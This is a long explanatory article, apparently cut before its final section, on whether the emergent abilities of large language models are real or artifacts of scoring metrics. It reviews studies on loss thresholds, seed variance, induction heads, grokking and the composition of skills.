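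But partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth score. Two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare sequences of words in the model's answer with a reference answer. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a common version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly, such as from 5% to 10%. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, and a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four. The jumps that Wei and colleagues found under these metrics could therefore still come from the scoring.

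Chance may have produced some of the jumps too. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families in BIG-bench. That makes about 88,000 combinations, though they put the total at about a million. Anyone who searches tens of thousands of curves for abrupt rises will find some that are only noise.

### Jumps made on purpose

If harsh scoring can create a jump, researchers should be able to use it to produce one where nobody has reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in computer vision, where they knew of no claims of emergent abilities.

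"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports an experiment with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. The networks were trained on a standard collection of photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as they grew. A second metric was the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff. For certain cutoffs, this score stayed near zero and then rose sharply, much like a published jump in language models' scores on a BIG-bench task about the periodic table.

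In another experiment, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually as the networks got larger. When the same networks got credit only for classifying every character in a short series correctly, they seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. A third type of network showed the same pattern with handwritten digits.

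Miranda told AIhub that this was like an interventional experiment because they changed only the metric and observed the effect. The result proves that scoring is enough to create a jump, but it can't establish that scoring created any particular jump in a language model.

### Could anyone have forecast the jump?

A researcher who has seen a whole rising curve can stretch the vertical scale until the curve looks straight. To forecast a jump, the researcher has to choose the scale before seeing the jump, extrapolate from small models, and convert the result back into the score being forecast.

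Schaeffer and colleagues studied already well-known jumps in existing models, and did not use the small models to predict the score of the largest. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes that researchers developed the alternative metrics only after discovering the jumps, and calls it an unresolved question whether such metrics can predict performance at untested scales. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a related objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. She said that Schaeffer's paper doesn't explain how to tell which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities are "still unpredictable". Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's senior author, said in the same article that the transition is much more predictable than people give it credit for.

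Commenters argued over the same point in a forum thread named after the paper, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*. One asked which rescaling anyone would have picked without hindsight, and what the new measures had predicted since. Another replied that partial credit for nearly correct answers is a natural idea, and predicted that progress on most benchmarks would stay smooth under edit distance and the Brier score. The hindsight objection is weak for the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and was already one of BIG-bench's metrics. It is more serious for edit distance, since few people would choose that to test addition.

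Even with the right measure, converting per-token accuracy back into an exact-match score is difficult for long answers. Suppose a developer forecasts that the next model will get each token of a 100-token answer right with probability 0.99, and the true figure turns out to be 0.995. The error is only half a percentage point per token, but the predicted exact-match score is 37% and the actual one is 61%.

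Arithmetic is also an unusually favourable case, because each sum has one correct answer whose digits can be checked one at a time. A working computer program can be written in countless ways, so the probability a model assigns to one reference version is a poor guide to whether it can write a program that works. CSET gives the example of a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours drawing up plans for biological attacks. It isn't obvious what continuous metric would have predicted the scale at which models would start to help. Windows on Theory adds that people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it.

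Wei replied to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it could predict the score that matters, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. The loss measurements in his own catalogue had not allowed him to predict jumps from smaller models. He wrote that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, while other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

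### Does partial credit matter?

Wei's main objection was that for many tasks people want an exact match. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. Although 37 is closer than −2.591, in his view partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would not help test whether the model can add. Benchmarks also influence research, so he thinks they should measure the behaviour people care about.

Miranda replied, in the interview with AIhub, that teachers don't mark people this way. A student who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, and nobody concludes from one slip that the student can't do maths. He suggested that researchers look for metrics that are close to the one they care about but don't change as abruptly.

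Wei and Schaeffer's team are mostly answering different questions. Wei is right about usefulness, since a user can't do much with a nearly correct sum, and a program that almost works may not run at all. But nearly correct answers help predict whether the next model will succeed, because they show whether models are getting closer to the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues say only that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting, and that anyone who prefers an all-or-nothing score may need a lot of test data. They also concede that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no studies on whether people's judgments have an all-or-nothing threshold.

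On long tasks, the abruptness can be real in practice even if the model improves smoothly at every part of the task. Windows on Theory points out that reasoning often requires many steps in a row, and one mistake can derail the whole attempt. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, finishes 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it finishes 90% of the time, so someone relying on it would see it go from usually failing to usually working.

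Even a score close to zero may matter when attempts are easy to repeat and success is easy to check. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and someone trying to break into a computer system may need only one success. That model would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, so a low exact-match score can make a dangerous ability seem further away than it is.

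### How far the claim goes

Schaeffer and colleagues weakened their claim between versions. In a preprint from May 2023, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the final version, it is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". In both versions, they say they are not claiming that language models cannot display emergent abilities. In the final version, they also allow that some abilities may really appear abruptly while others are effects of the metric.

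Public statements about the paper went further than its experiments support. The experiments concern a few benchmarks with known answers, and none of them forecast a new ability. Rylan Schaeffer, the lead author, said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, and that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the paper had led to the 2022 catalogue being "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

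Some reported patterns don't fit the formula. Whenever p rises, p^L rises too, so exact match can't turn steady improvement into a decline followed by a recovery. Wei cites such U-shaped curves and doubts that any change of metric would make them smooth or predictable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since other researchers have found sharp transitions under continuous metrics too.

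## Do jumps remain when the scoring is smooth?

On some tasks, abilities still appear suddenly when researchers score the same models with a continuous metric, so harsh scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. The most detailed evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), for which researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained more than 30 language models from scratch.

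### Scores plotted against loss

Du and colleagues gave all their models the same mix of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and the same architecture, so the losses were comparable. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. About every 43 billion tokens, the researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and tested it on 12 datasets, six in English and six in Chinese. The datasets covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exam questions and mathematical word problems.

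When the researchers plotted score against loss, the points from all three models fell on a single curve for each dataset. A small model late in training and a large one early in training did about equally well if they had the same loss. When they plotted score against compute instead, the models followed different curves on most tasks. Results from another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion training tokens, also fell largely on shared curves when plotted against loss.

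On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2, which is a perplexity of 9, and then began to rise. Du and colleagues describe the pattern with a formula:

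score above chance = 0 if loss ≥ η, and f(loss) if loss < η

Here η is the loss threshold, and f grows as the loss falls. Someone who tested only checkpoints with losses above 2.2 would have seen a flat line and, by extrapolating it, predicted that the models would never learn the task. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

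A loss threshold η implies a size threshold only when the amount of training text is fixed. The loss is then L + (n/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, L is the value the loss approaches as N grows, and n and α are constants. The score rises above chance once N exceeds n/(η − L)^(1/α). With more text, a smaller model can reach the same loss. Using the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for their own training text, a model trained on 100 billion tokens would need about 9 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2, while one trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would need only about 1 billion. This would help explain why abilities that seemed to require very large models soon appeared in smaller ones.

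The curves bend at the threshold loss of 2.2, but below it scores climb gradually rather than jumping. These results therefore support the claim that abilities can't always be predicted from weaker models more than the claim that abilities appear all at once.

The evidence for the threshold rests on only three training runs, because none of the 28 smaller models got clearly above chance on the four difficult datasets. Each run supplied about 60 or 70 checkpoints, though, far more points than any curve in the 2022 catalogue. Du and colleagues also saw a turning point on three BIG-bench tasks from that catalogue. They could not check the threshold on other developers' models, because even the largest model in Pythia, a family with public checkpoints, stays at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not released checkpoints for its LLaMA models. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this text and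 tokenizer, and it is a separate question whether models trained on different data have equal ability at equal loss.

### The threshold under continuous metrics

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions has a cutoff, so Du and colleagues rescored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the average probability the model gave to the correct option. This probability stayed flat and then began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did.

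The other was the Brier score, for which lower is better. It began to improve before the threshold, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. Suppose one model always gives option A a probability of 100%. A is correct on a quarter of the questions, so the model scores 0 on those and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A second model gives every option 25% and scores 0.75 on every question, half the first model's average, even though neither model's answers depend on the question.

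The chance-level Brier score for four options is 0.75, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 may only mean that the model has stopped favouring one letter. On MMLU and C-Eval, the score did not fall below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps in LaMDA's results disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues used the same argument against these rescored results. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the four tasks shown. If so, the smooth curves mostly show smaller models' scores improving toward what guessing would get. The calculation assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. Du and colleagues inferred this because one published score otherwise looked too low.

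They make a related objection to measuring only the probability of the correct answer. The 2022 study *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* had found that this measure improved smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. But as a model gets better at predicting a certain kind of text, the wrong options can become more probable too. To answer correctly, the model must give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones, and in that study the gap between them appeared only near the end of training. Wei and colleagues reported that loss on correct answers fell while accuracy stayed at chance, and the objection may also apply to that result.

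This is good evidence that the cutoff in accuracy did not cause the flat stretch on the two exam benchmarks. It doesn't show whether the same is true of the math word problems, which Du and colleagues scored only by exact match.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 public models on six multiple-choice tasks where earlier work had reported jumps. Their continuous metric was a variant of the Brier score that considers only the correct option:

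score = −(1 − p)²

Here p is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives to the listed options. Guessing among four options scores −0.56, and a perfect answer scores 0. With this metric, scores still rose sharply on MMLU above about 3 × 10^22 training operations, and on BIG-bench's arithmetic questions above about 6 × 10^22. Scores on a set of questions in Persian improved smoothly.

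Wu and Lo then sorted each task's questions into ten groups by difficulty. As compute increased, models got worse and then better on the hardest questions. On the easiest, they got better, then worse, then steadily better. The overall score began to rise steeply at about the point where performance on the easy questions stopped declining. Until then, the two trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed roughly flat.

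One of the hard MMLU questions asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The weaker models gave the correct answer a probability of only 18% on average, and gave 29% to the option that would have been right without the "doesn't". The inverse scaling contest had found the same kind of mistake with negated questions. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest a link to double descent, a known pattern in which growing networks first get worse, because they fit the noise in their training data, and then improve.

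The sorting may have produced part of this pattern. Wu and Lo defined a question as easy if the weaker models scored well on it. But those models were close to guessing on the task as a whole, so they may have got some of the "easy" questions right by luck or habit. One of these questions was roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The weaker models gave a probability of 44% to the first option (90% of Americans), 30% to the second (70%), 17% to the third (50%) and 9% to the fourth (30%). That looks more like a habit of favoring options near the top of the list than knowledge of the 1930s. A somewhat better model without this habit would do worse on such questions and better on those where it had led to wrong answers.

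Wu and Lo checked three tasks without reported jumps and found no such opposite trends. This counts against the idea that sorting alone creates the pattern, though weaker models may also have guessed less on those tasks.

A task can be scored with more than one continuous metric, and whether a jump remains can depend on the choice. When Wu and Lo used the raw probability of the correct option, without dividing by the total probability of the listed options, the sharp rise disappeared for arithmetic but remained for MMLU. They preferred the divided version because it was more closely related to accuracy. The MMLU result is more convincing than the arithmetic one because the rise appeared under both metrics.

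Wu and Lo also tried to forecast the rise. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the takeoff point, then averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. For MMLU, this predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. But they located the takeoff point by eye on the complete plot and chose the form of the curves to match trends they had already seen. More flexible curves forecast poorly. A developer who didn't know a jump was coming would have had less information to work with.

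### The same model trained many times

Both studies compare models that developers usually trained only once. Zhao and colleagues instead repeated their counting and addition runs with many random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's starting point and data order. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained another 250 of each size to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. The tests therefore measured whether a network had learned a method that also works on longer problems.

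The table uses invented numbers to show how the share of runs that succeed affects a scaling curve. In this example, every successful run scores 90% and every failed run scores 5%.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Very large | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, although no run scores close to it. A researcher who trains one model of each size will most likely see a jump from 5% to 90%. In the addition experiment, the most common accuracy jumped like this, while the average accuracy and the share of runs that scored above 20% changed much more gradually.

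To check whether exact match had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by its highest loss on any single token, which is a continuous measure. The runs still formed two groups. The researchers chose the highest loss because mistakes were rare, and an average over the whole answer would have hidden them.

One change was abrupt even across hundreds of runs. No run succeeded below a certain size, and in the addition experiment successful runs appeared only once the networks had three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. The networks had to be larger still before most runs succeeded. If large language models behave the same way, an ability may first appear in a published curve at a size well above the smallest that can support it.

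The split can also make larger models look worse. In the counting experiment, the successful runs kept improving as the networks got wider, but average accuracy fell and then recovered because the share of runs that succeeded changed. Such changes might explain some of the U-shaped curves that Wei cited.

In another experiment, networks learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule and a simpler one, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. The simpler rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On sentences where the two rules give different questions, most of the 80 three-layer networks scored around 70%. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the simpler rule and applied it consistently.

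To use less compute than full training would for larger language models, Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced parts of the last layers with random numbers and trained each model further on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions. When practice questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near 0% on MMLU and the other 25% or more. All the copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better.

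This is weaker evidence about abilities than it first appears. Guessing gives 25%, so a model near 0% is failing to give its answer in the required format, and the split mainly separates models that relearned the format from those that didn't. The copies also shared nearly all of their original training. One finding does bear directly on scaling laws, though. The losses on MMLU questions were clustered, but the training losses of the same 80 runs spread smoothly around a single peak, so the split couldn't be seen in the training loss.

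Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in models trained from scratch on ordinary text. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten runs of each size, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing varied from run to run, though larger models learned earlier on average. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue the sequence, but every run at 160 million and 410 million parameters did.

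Even this continuous metric can exaggerate a change. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 6 to 3 to 0, the token's probability rises from 0.2% to 5% to 100%. But here the change took less than 1% of the training run, so it is unlikely to be a slow improvement that only looks abrupt.

A much broader comparison found no sharp jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2026) describes work by Sun and Wang, who analysed 1,186 public models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Scores changed gradually with size on all 12, though not always upwards. The models came from many developers and differed in their training data. If each family jumps at a different size, the combined curve will be gradual, just as an average over seeds is. The result therefore helps predict how a typical model of a given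 size will score, but it can't rule out jumps within a single family.

### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

Some of the evidence comes from small models. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. They had it write text at intervals during training and counted the real and invented words. Around steps 230 to 250, the average real word grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different invented words peaked and then dropped sharply, while the loss fell smoothly throughout.

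Hong and Hong argue that this answers Schaeffer and colleagues because measures such as average word length are continuous. But they measured text in which the model had generally chosen the most probable next character, so a small rise in one character's probability can switch the output from another character to that one. A word also counts as real only if every letter is right, which brings back the all-or-nothing scoring they meant to avoid. The experiment shows that what a model writes can change rapidly while its loss changes smoothly, but it is poor evidence that the model itself changed as rapidly as its output. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they tested only one architecture and one text, and that other ways of choosing characters might shift the transition.

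Stronger small-scale evidence comes from a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, as described by Berti and colleagues. The researchers mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and tested how well models learned the facts in them. Performance changed abruptly both as the models grew and as the share of biographies increased. Both abrupt changes also appeared in the models' loss on text held back from training.

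In these experiments, only Du and colleagues trained large models from scratch. Training their 32-billion-parameter model took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly one and a half times as many as GPT-3. Their results show that a flat stretch under continuous metrics can occur at that scale, but they ran each size only once, so they couldn't measure how much the threshold depends on luck. The experiments with many seeds can measure this, but only in small networks or partly retrained ones. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

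In both sets of experiments with many seeds, larger models learned a given task more reliably, so luck may matter little for tasks that are easy for a large model. But at any size, some tasks are only just within reach, and those are the ones where a jump would be a surprise. Zhao and colleagues argue that a forecast for these tasks needs to include both the probability that a run will succeed and the score of a successful run. A developer who can afford to train its largest model only once could not check that probability afterwards, because one run gives only a single success or failure.

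## What could make a network learn something suddenly?

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even if it learns each skill abruptly, as long as it learns many skills at different times. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a formula that produces the same kind of power law as a scaling law.

### How many small steps add up to a smooth curve

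Michaud and colleagues assume that predicting text takes a very long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. At any moment a model either has a given skill or lacks it. It learns the most useful skills first, and a larger model or a longer training run gets further down the list. They also assume that the usefulness of the skills follows a power law:

share of tokens that need skill k ∝ 1/k^(a+1)

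Here a is a positive constant. Suppose that each token needs only one skill, and that learning a skill lowers the loss by the same amount on every token that needs it. A model with the first n skills then has an excess loss, meaning loss that further learning could remove, in proportion to the share of tokens that need a later skill. That share is the sum of 1/k^(a+1) over every k above n. For a large n, an integral gives nearly the same result as the sum:

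excess loss ∝ ∫ from n to ∞ of k^−(a+1) dk = n^−a / a

So the excess loss falls as n^−a. If a is 0.5, going from 100 skills to 1,000 divides the excess loss by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. The table shows the same case over a wider range.

| Skills learned | Share of tokens that need the last one learned | Share of tokens that need a skill not yet learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 7.7% |
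| 1,000 | 0.001% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.00004% | 0.8% |

The thousandth skill helps with about one token in 80,000, so learning it barely changes the average loss.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, then n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the excess loss falls as size^−a. If a model must see a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, each further skill requires more text because it is rarer, so the excess loss falls more slowly with more text, as data^−(a/(a+1)). When a is 0.5, making the model ten times larger divides the excess loss by 3.2, while using ten times as much text divides it by 2.2.

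This would also explain why some benchmark scores rise suddenly and others gradually. A score rises suddenly if the task depends on one skill, or on several that are close together on the list, and gradually if the skills are far apart. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast when a skill will appear if they could estimate how often it helps to predict the training text. Such an estimate would be hard to make for a skill that nobody has thought of yet.

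### How well the theory fits real models

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data they built to satisfy its assumptions. They made 500 puzzles. In each, a network receives 100 random bits (zeros and ones) and must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. The frequencies of the puzzles followed the power law, with a = 0.4. During training, the loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each puzzle, while the average loss fell as a power law. Networks also did not learn a given puzzle if their size or amount of training data was below a rough threshold for that puzzle.

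Some of the theory's predictions were inaccurate even in this experiment. It predicted that the loss would fall with training steps at an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45, because many puzzles took less time to learn than expected. The experiment shows that abrupt learning can produce a scaling law, but language may not work like the puzzles.

To look for evidence in language, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They interpret this to mean that predicting most tokens takes more than one skill. This interpretation makes the theory difficult to refute, because the loss on a token that takes enough skills will fall as gradually as if there were no separate skills. The researchers acknowledge that a smooth process might be the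 simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one run of each size.

They also tried to find the skills directly. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they calculated the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that token would push each parameter. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model uses the same internal parts to predict them. Many of the groups made sense. One contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence.

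If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should also follow a power law. From the way Pythia's loss falls with model size, Michaud and colleagues expected an exponent of 1.08. They measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This supports the theory only weakly, because the same method gave about 1.1 on their own puzzles, where the true exponent was 1.4. The expected value is also uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose formula has a floor for the loss, found an exponent of 0.34 for model size. That would imply 1.34 for the groups, which is slightly closer to the measured value.

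Other theories reach similar curves from different assumptions. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law from the barriers a network must cross to improve, if their heights follow an exponential distribution, without assuming a power law in how often a model needs each skill. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. Its "Domino" model, in which finishing one skill starts the learning of the next, fits published exponents somewhat better. But neither model predicts any improvement with size if the frequencies of skills fall exactly as 1/k. Because several theories can produce a power law, finding one in real losses is only weak evidence for any particular theory.

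### Induction heads

One skill that real language models learn abruptly is in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of a text to predict later parts. Few-shot prompts rely on this skill, and researchers know a good deal about the mechanism behind it.

Transformers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared once and the text reaches "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely. The induction head works with another head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with information about the token before it.

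Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training at Anthropic for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. The difference was under 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training in models of many sizes. A difference of 0.4 means perplexity was a third lower at the 500th token than at the 50th.

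Induction heads formed during the same period, and the change made a visible bump in the training loss, which is unusual. Olsson and colleagues point out that learning a skill such as arithmetic would affect the loss far too little to see.

An ordinary transformer needs two layers to build an induction head, and models with one layer never got good at in-context learning. To test whether the heads cause the learning, the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough. One-layer models then got good at in-context learning too, and models with more layers did so earlier than before. In small models, removing the induction heads after training greatly reduced in-context learning.

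The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training, so two changes could seem to coincide without being closely linked. Another internal change could have caused both.

The new skill made some predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing the word "Dursleys", which the text repeats. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

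The change is probably sudden because the two heads are of little use for this skill until both work. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar change in small transformers that had to label an item using labelled examples in the prompt. For a while they chose at random between the two labels in the prompt. Then, as induction heads formed, the loss suddenly dropped to nearly zero and accuracy reached 99.99%.

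Sudden learning during training doesn't have to produce a jump between models of different sizes. In the Anthropic models, the change was complete after 5 billion tokens, only 1 or 2% of the way through training for the large ones. A plot of finished models would therefore show no jump in this skill, except between models with one layer and those with more.

### Grokking

A network can also fit its training examples perfectly long before it learns the general rule. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small transformers that learned arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours, where 1 divided by 2 is 49 because 2 × 49 is 98, which is the same as 1.

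The researchers trained a network on half of all possible division problems and tested it on the other half. It got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps. On the test problems, it improved very little before step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only at about step 1,000,000. They named this delayed improvement grokking.

The delay depends on the amount of data. On a related task, when the network trained on 25 to 30% of the problems, each further cut of 1% lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, scores on the training and test problems rose more or less together.

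In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside the network during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The trained network turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles with trigonometric formulas, and converts the result into the answer. It does this at five frequencies, each a different way of spacing the numbers around a circle.

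Because the researchers knew the method, they could measure how much of it the network had built. Restricted loss keeps only those five frequencies in the network's output and shows how well the rotation method would work alone. Excluded loss removes the five frequencies and tests the network on its training sums. Removing them does little harm while the network relies on memory, but a lot once it relies on rotation.

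For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized the sums. From pass 1,400 to 9,400, it was building the rotation method. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the test loss suddenly dropped as the memorized answers disappeared.

Weight decay, a standard part of training that steadily shrinks the parameters, caused this last change. The rotation method works with smaller parameters than memorization does, so once it works, weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks in this experiment did not grok.

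It isn't clear how much of this applies to large language models. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, so it can occur outside arithmetic but depends on the details of training. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, note that a language model is often trained on each piece of text only once or a few times, and has almost the same loss on new text as on its training text. That makes a long delay between memorizing and generalizing less likely. More generally, a working method can form inside a network well before any score improves.

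### Progress that the loss does not show

Memorization can't explain every plateau. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained a network on puzzles like those of Michaud and colleagues. They gave it new random examples at every step, so it had nothing to memorize, but its learning still plateaued.

These puzzles are hard because a partly right guess does no better than a random one. If the answer depends on three of 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and a rule based on any wrong set is right only half the time, even if two of its three bits are correct. Many types of network nevertheless solved small versions. For most of these networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then quickly fell to zero.

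Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs, which suggests the networks weren't just searching at random until they got lucky, because a random search is most likely to succeed at the very beginning. How long a network took to learn depended mostly on its random starting parameters and much less on which examples it saw.

Their mathematical analysis gives a better explanation. At the start of training, the gradient for the three bits that matter differs slightly from the gradient for the rest. Each training step makes the network rely slightly more on the right bits, but its answers hardly improve until that reliance is strong. For a simplified network, Barak and colleagues proved that the error stays at 49% or higher for nearly all of the time before success, compared with 50% for guessing.

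Here the loss itself plateaus, so a score with partial credit would not reveal the progress. The progress was visible in how far the most-changed parameter had moved from its starting value. This distance grew steadily during the plateau, and it grew differently in a network trained on random answers.

Two of the network designs had no plateau; their error fell steadily from the start. So a network's design, as well as the task, can affect whether learning looks sudden.

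### Abilities that need several skills

If a task needs several skills at once and a model's failures at them are independent, the model's chance of success is the product of its chances for each skill. Exact match on an answer of several tokens works the same way, since every token must be right. The ability can therefore appear late and quickly even if each skill improves steadily.

If each skill is itself all-or-nothing, as in the quantization model, a network gains an ability when it learns the last skill that ability needs. A network can't do a task that needs skills 50, 400 and 900 until it learns skill 900, even if it learned the other two long before.

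Okawa, Lubana and colleagues tested this idea in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), using small diffusion models, a type of network that generates images. Each training image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The training set of 5,000 images left out some combinations, which the researchers then asked the models to generate. The models first learned to produce new combinations that differed from the training images in one property, and later those that differed in two. The ability to combine properties appeared suddenly, after the models had made progress on each property separately.

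Okawa and colleagues defined accuracy as the product of three probabilities, one each for the right shape, colour and size. Part of the suddenness therefore comes from how accuracy is scored, as it does with exact match. They also warn against applying their results directly to large models, and compare their small models to laboratory animals in medical research.

Arora and Goyal reach a different conclusion about speed. They treat a text as many short pieces, each of which takes a random handful of skills to understand. One example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. If a model gives the councilmen and the demonstrators a probability of 50% each, its excess loss on the question of who feared violence is 0.69. Arora and Goyal assume that wrong answers to such questions closely track the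 excess loss in a scaling law, so a model that follows the law must make fewer of these mistakes as it grows.

From this they prove that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. Since most tasks improve gradually, they think "slow emergence" is the more accurate term.

Their argument also implies that models do more than repeat combinations of skills they have seen. With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 400 trillion combinations of four, roughly 300 times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training text. A model that can handle even a tenth of them must combine skills in ways that never appeared in its training text.

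The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. When each of five skills improves from 50% to 70%, success at a task that needs all five rises from 3% to 17%. When each improves from 98% to 99%, success rises only from 90% to 95%. A combined ability therefore appears quickly mainly when its parts are still unreliable. Arora and Goyal's result also depends on skills mixing at random in text. They may mix less evenly in real text, and Okawa and colleagues found that models took considerably longer to combine properties that were rare in training.

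### Why larger models keep rare skills

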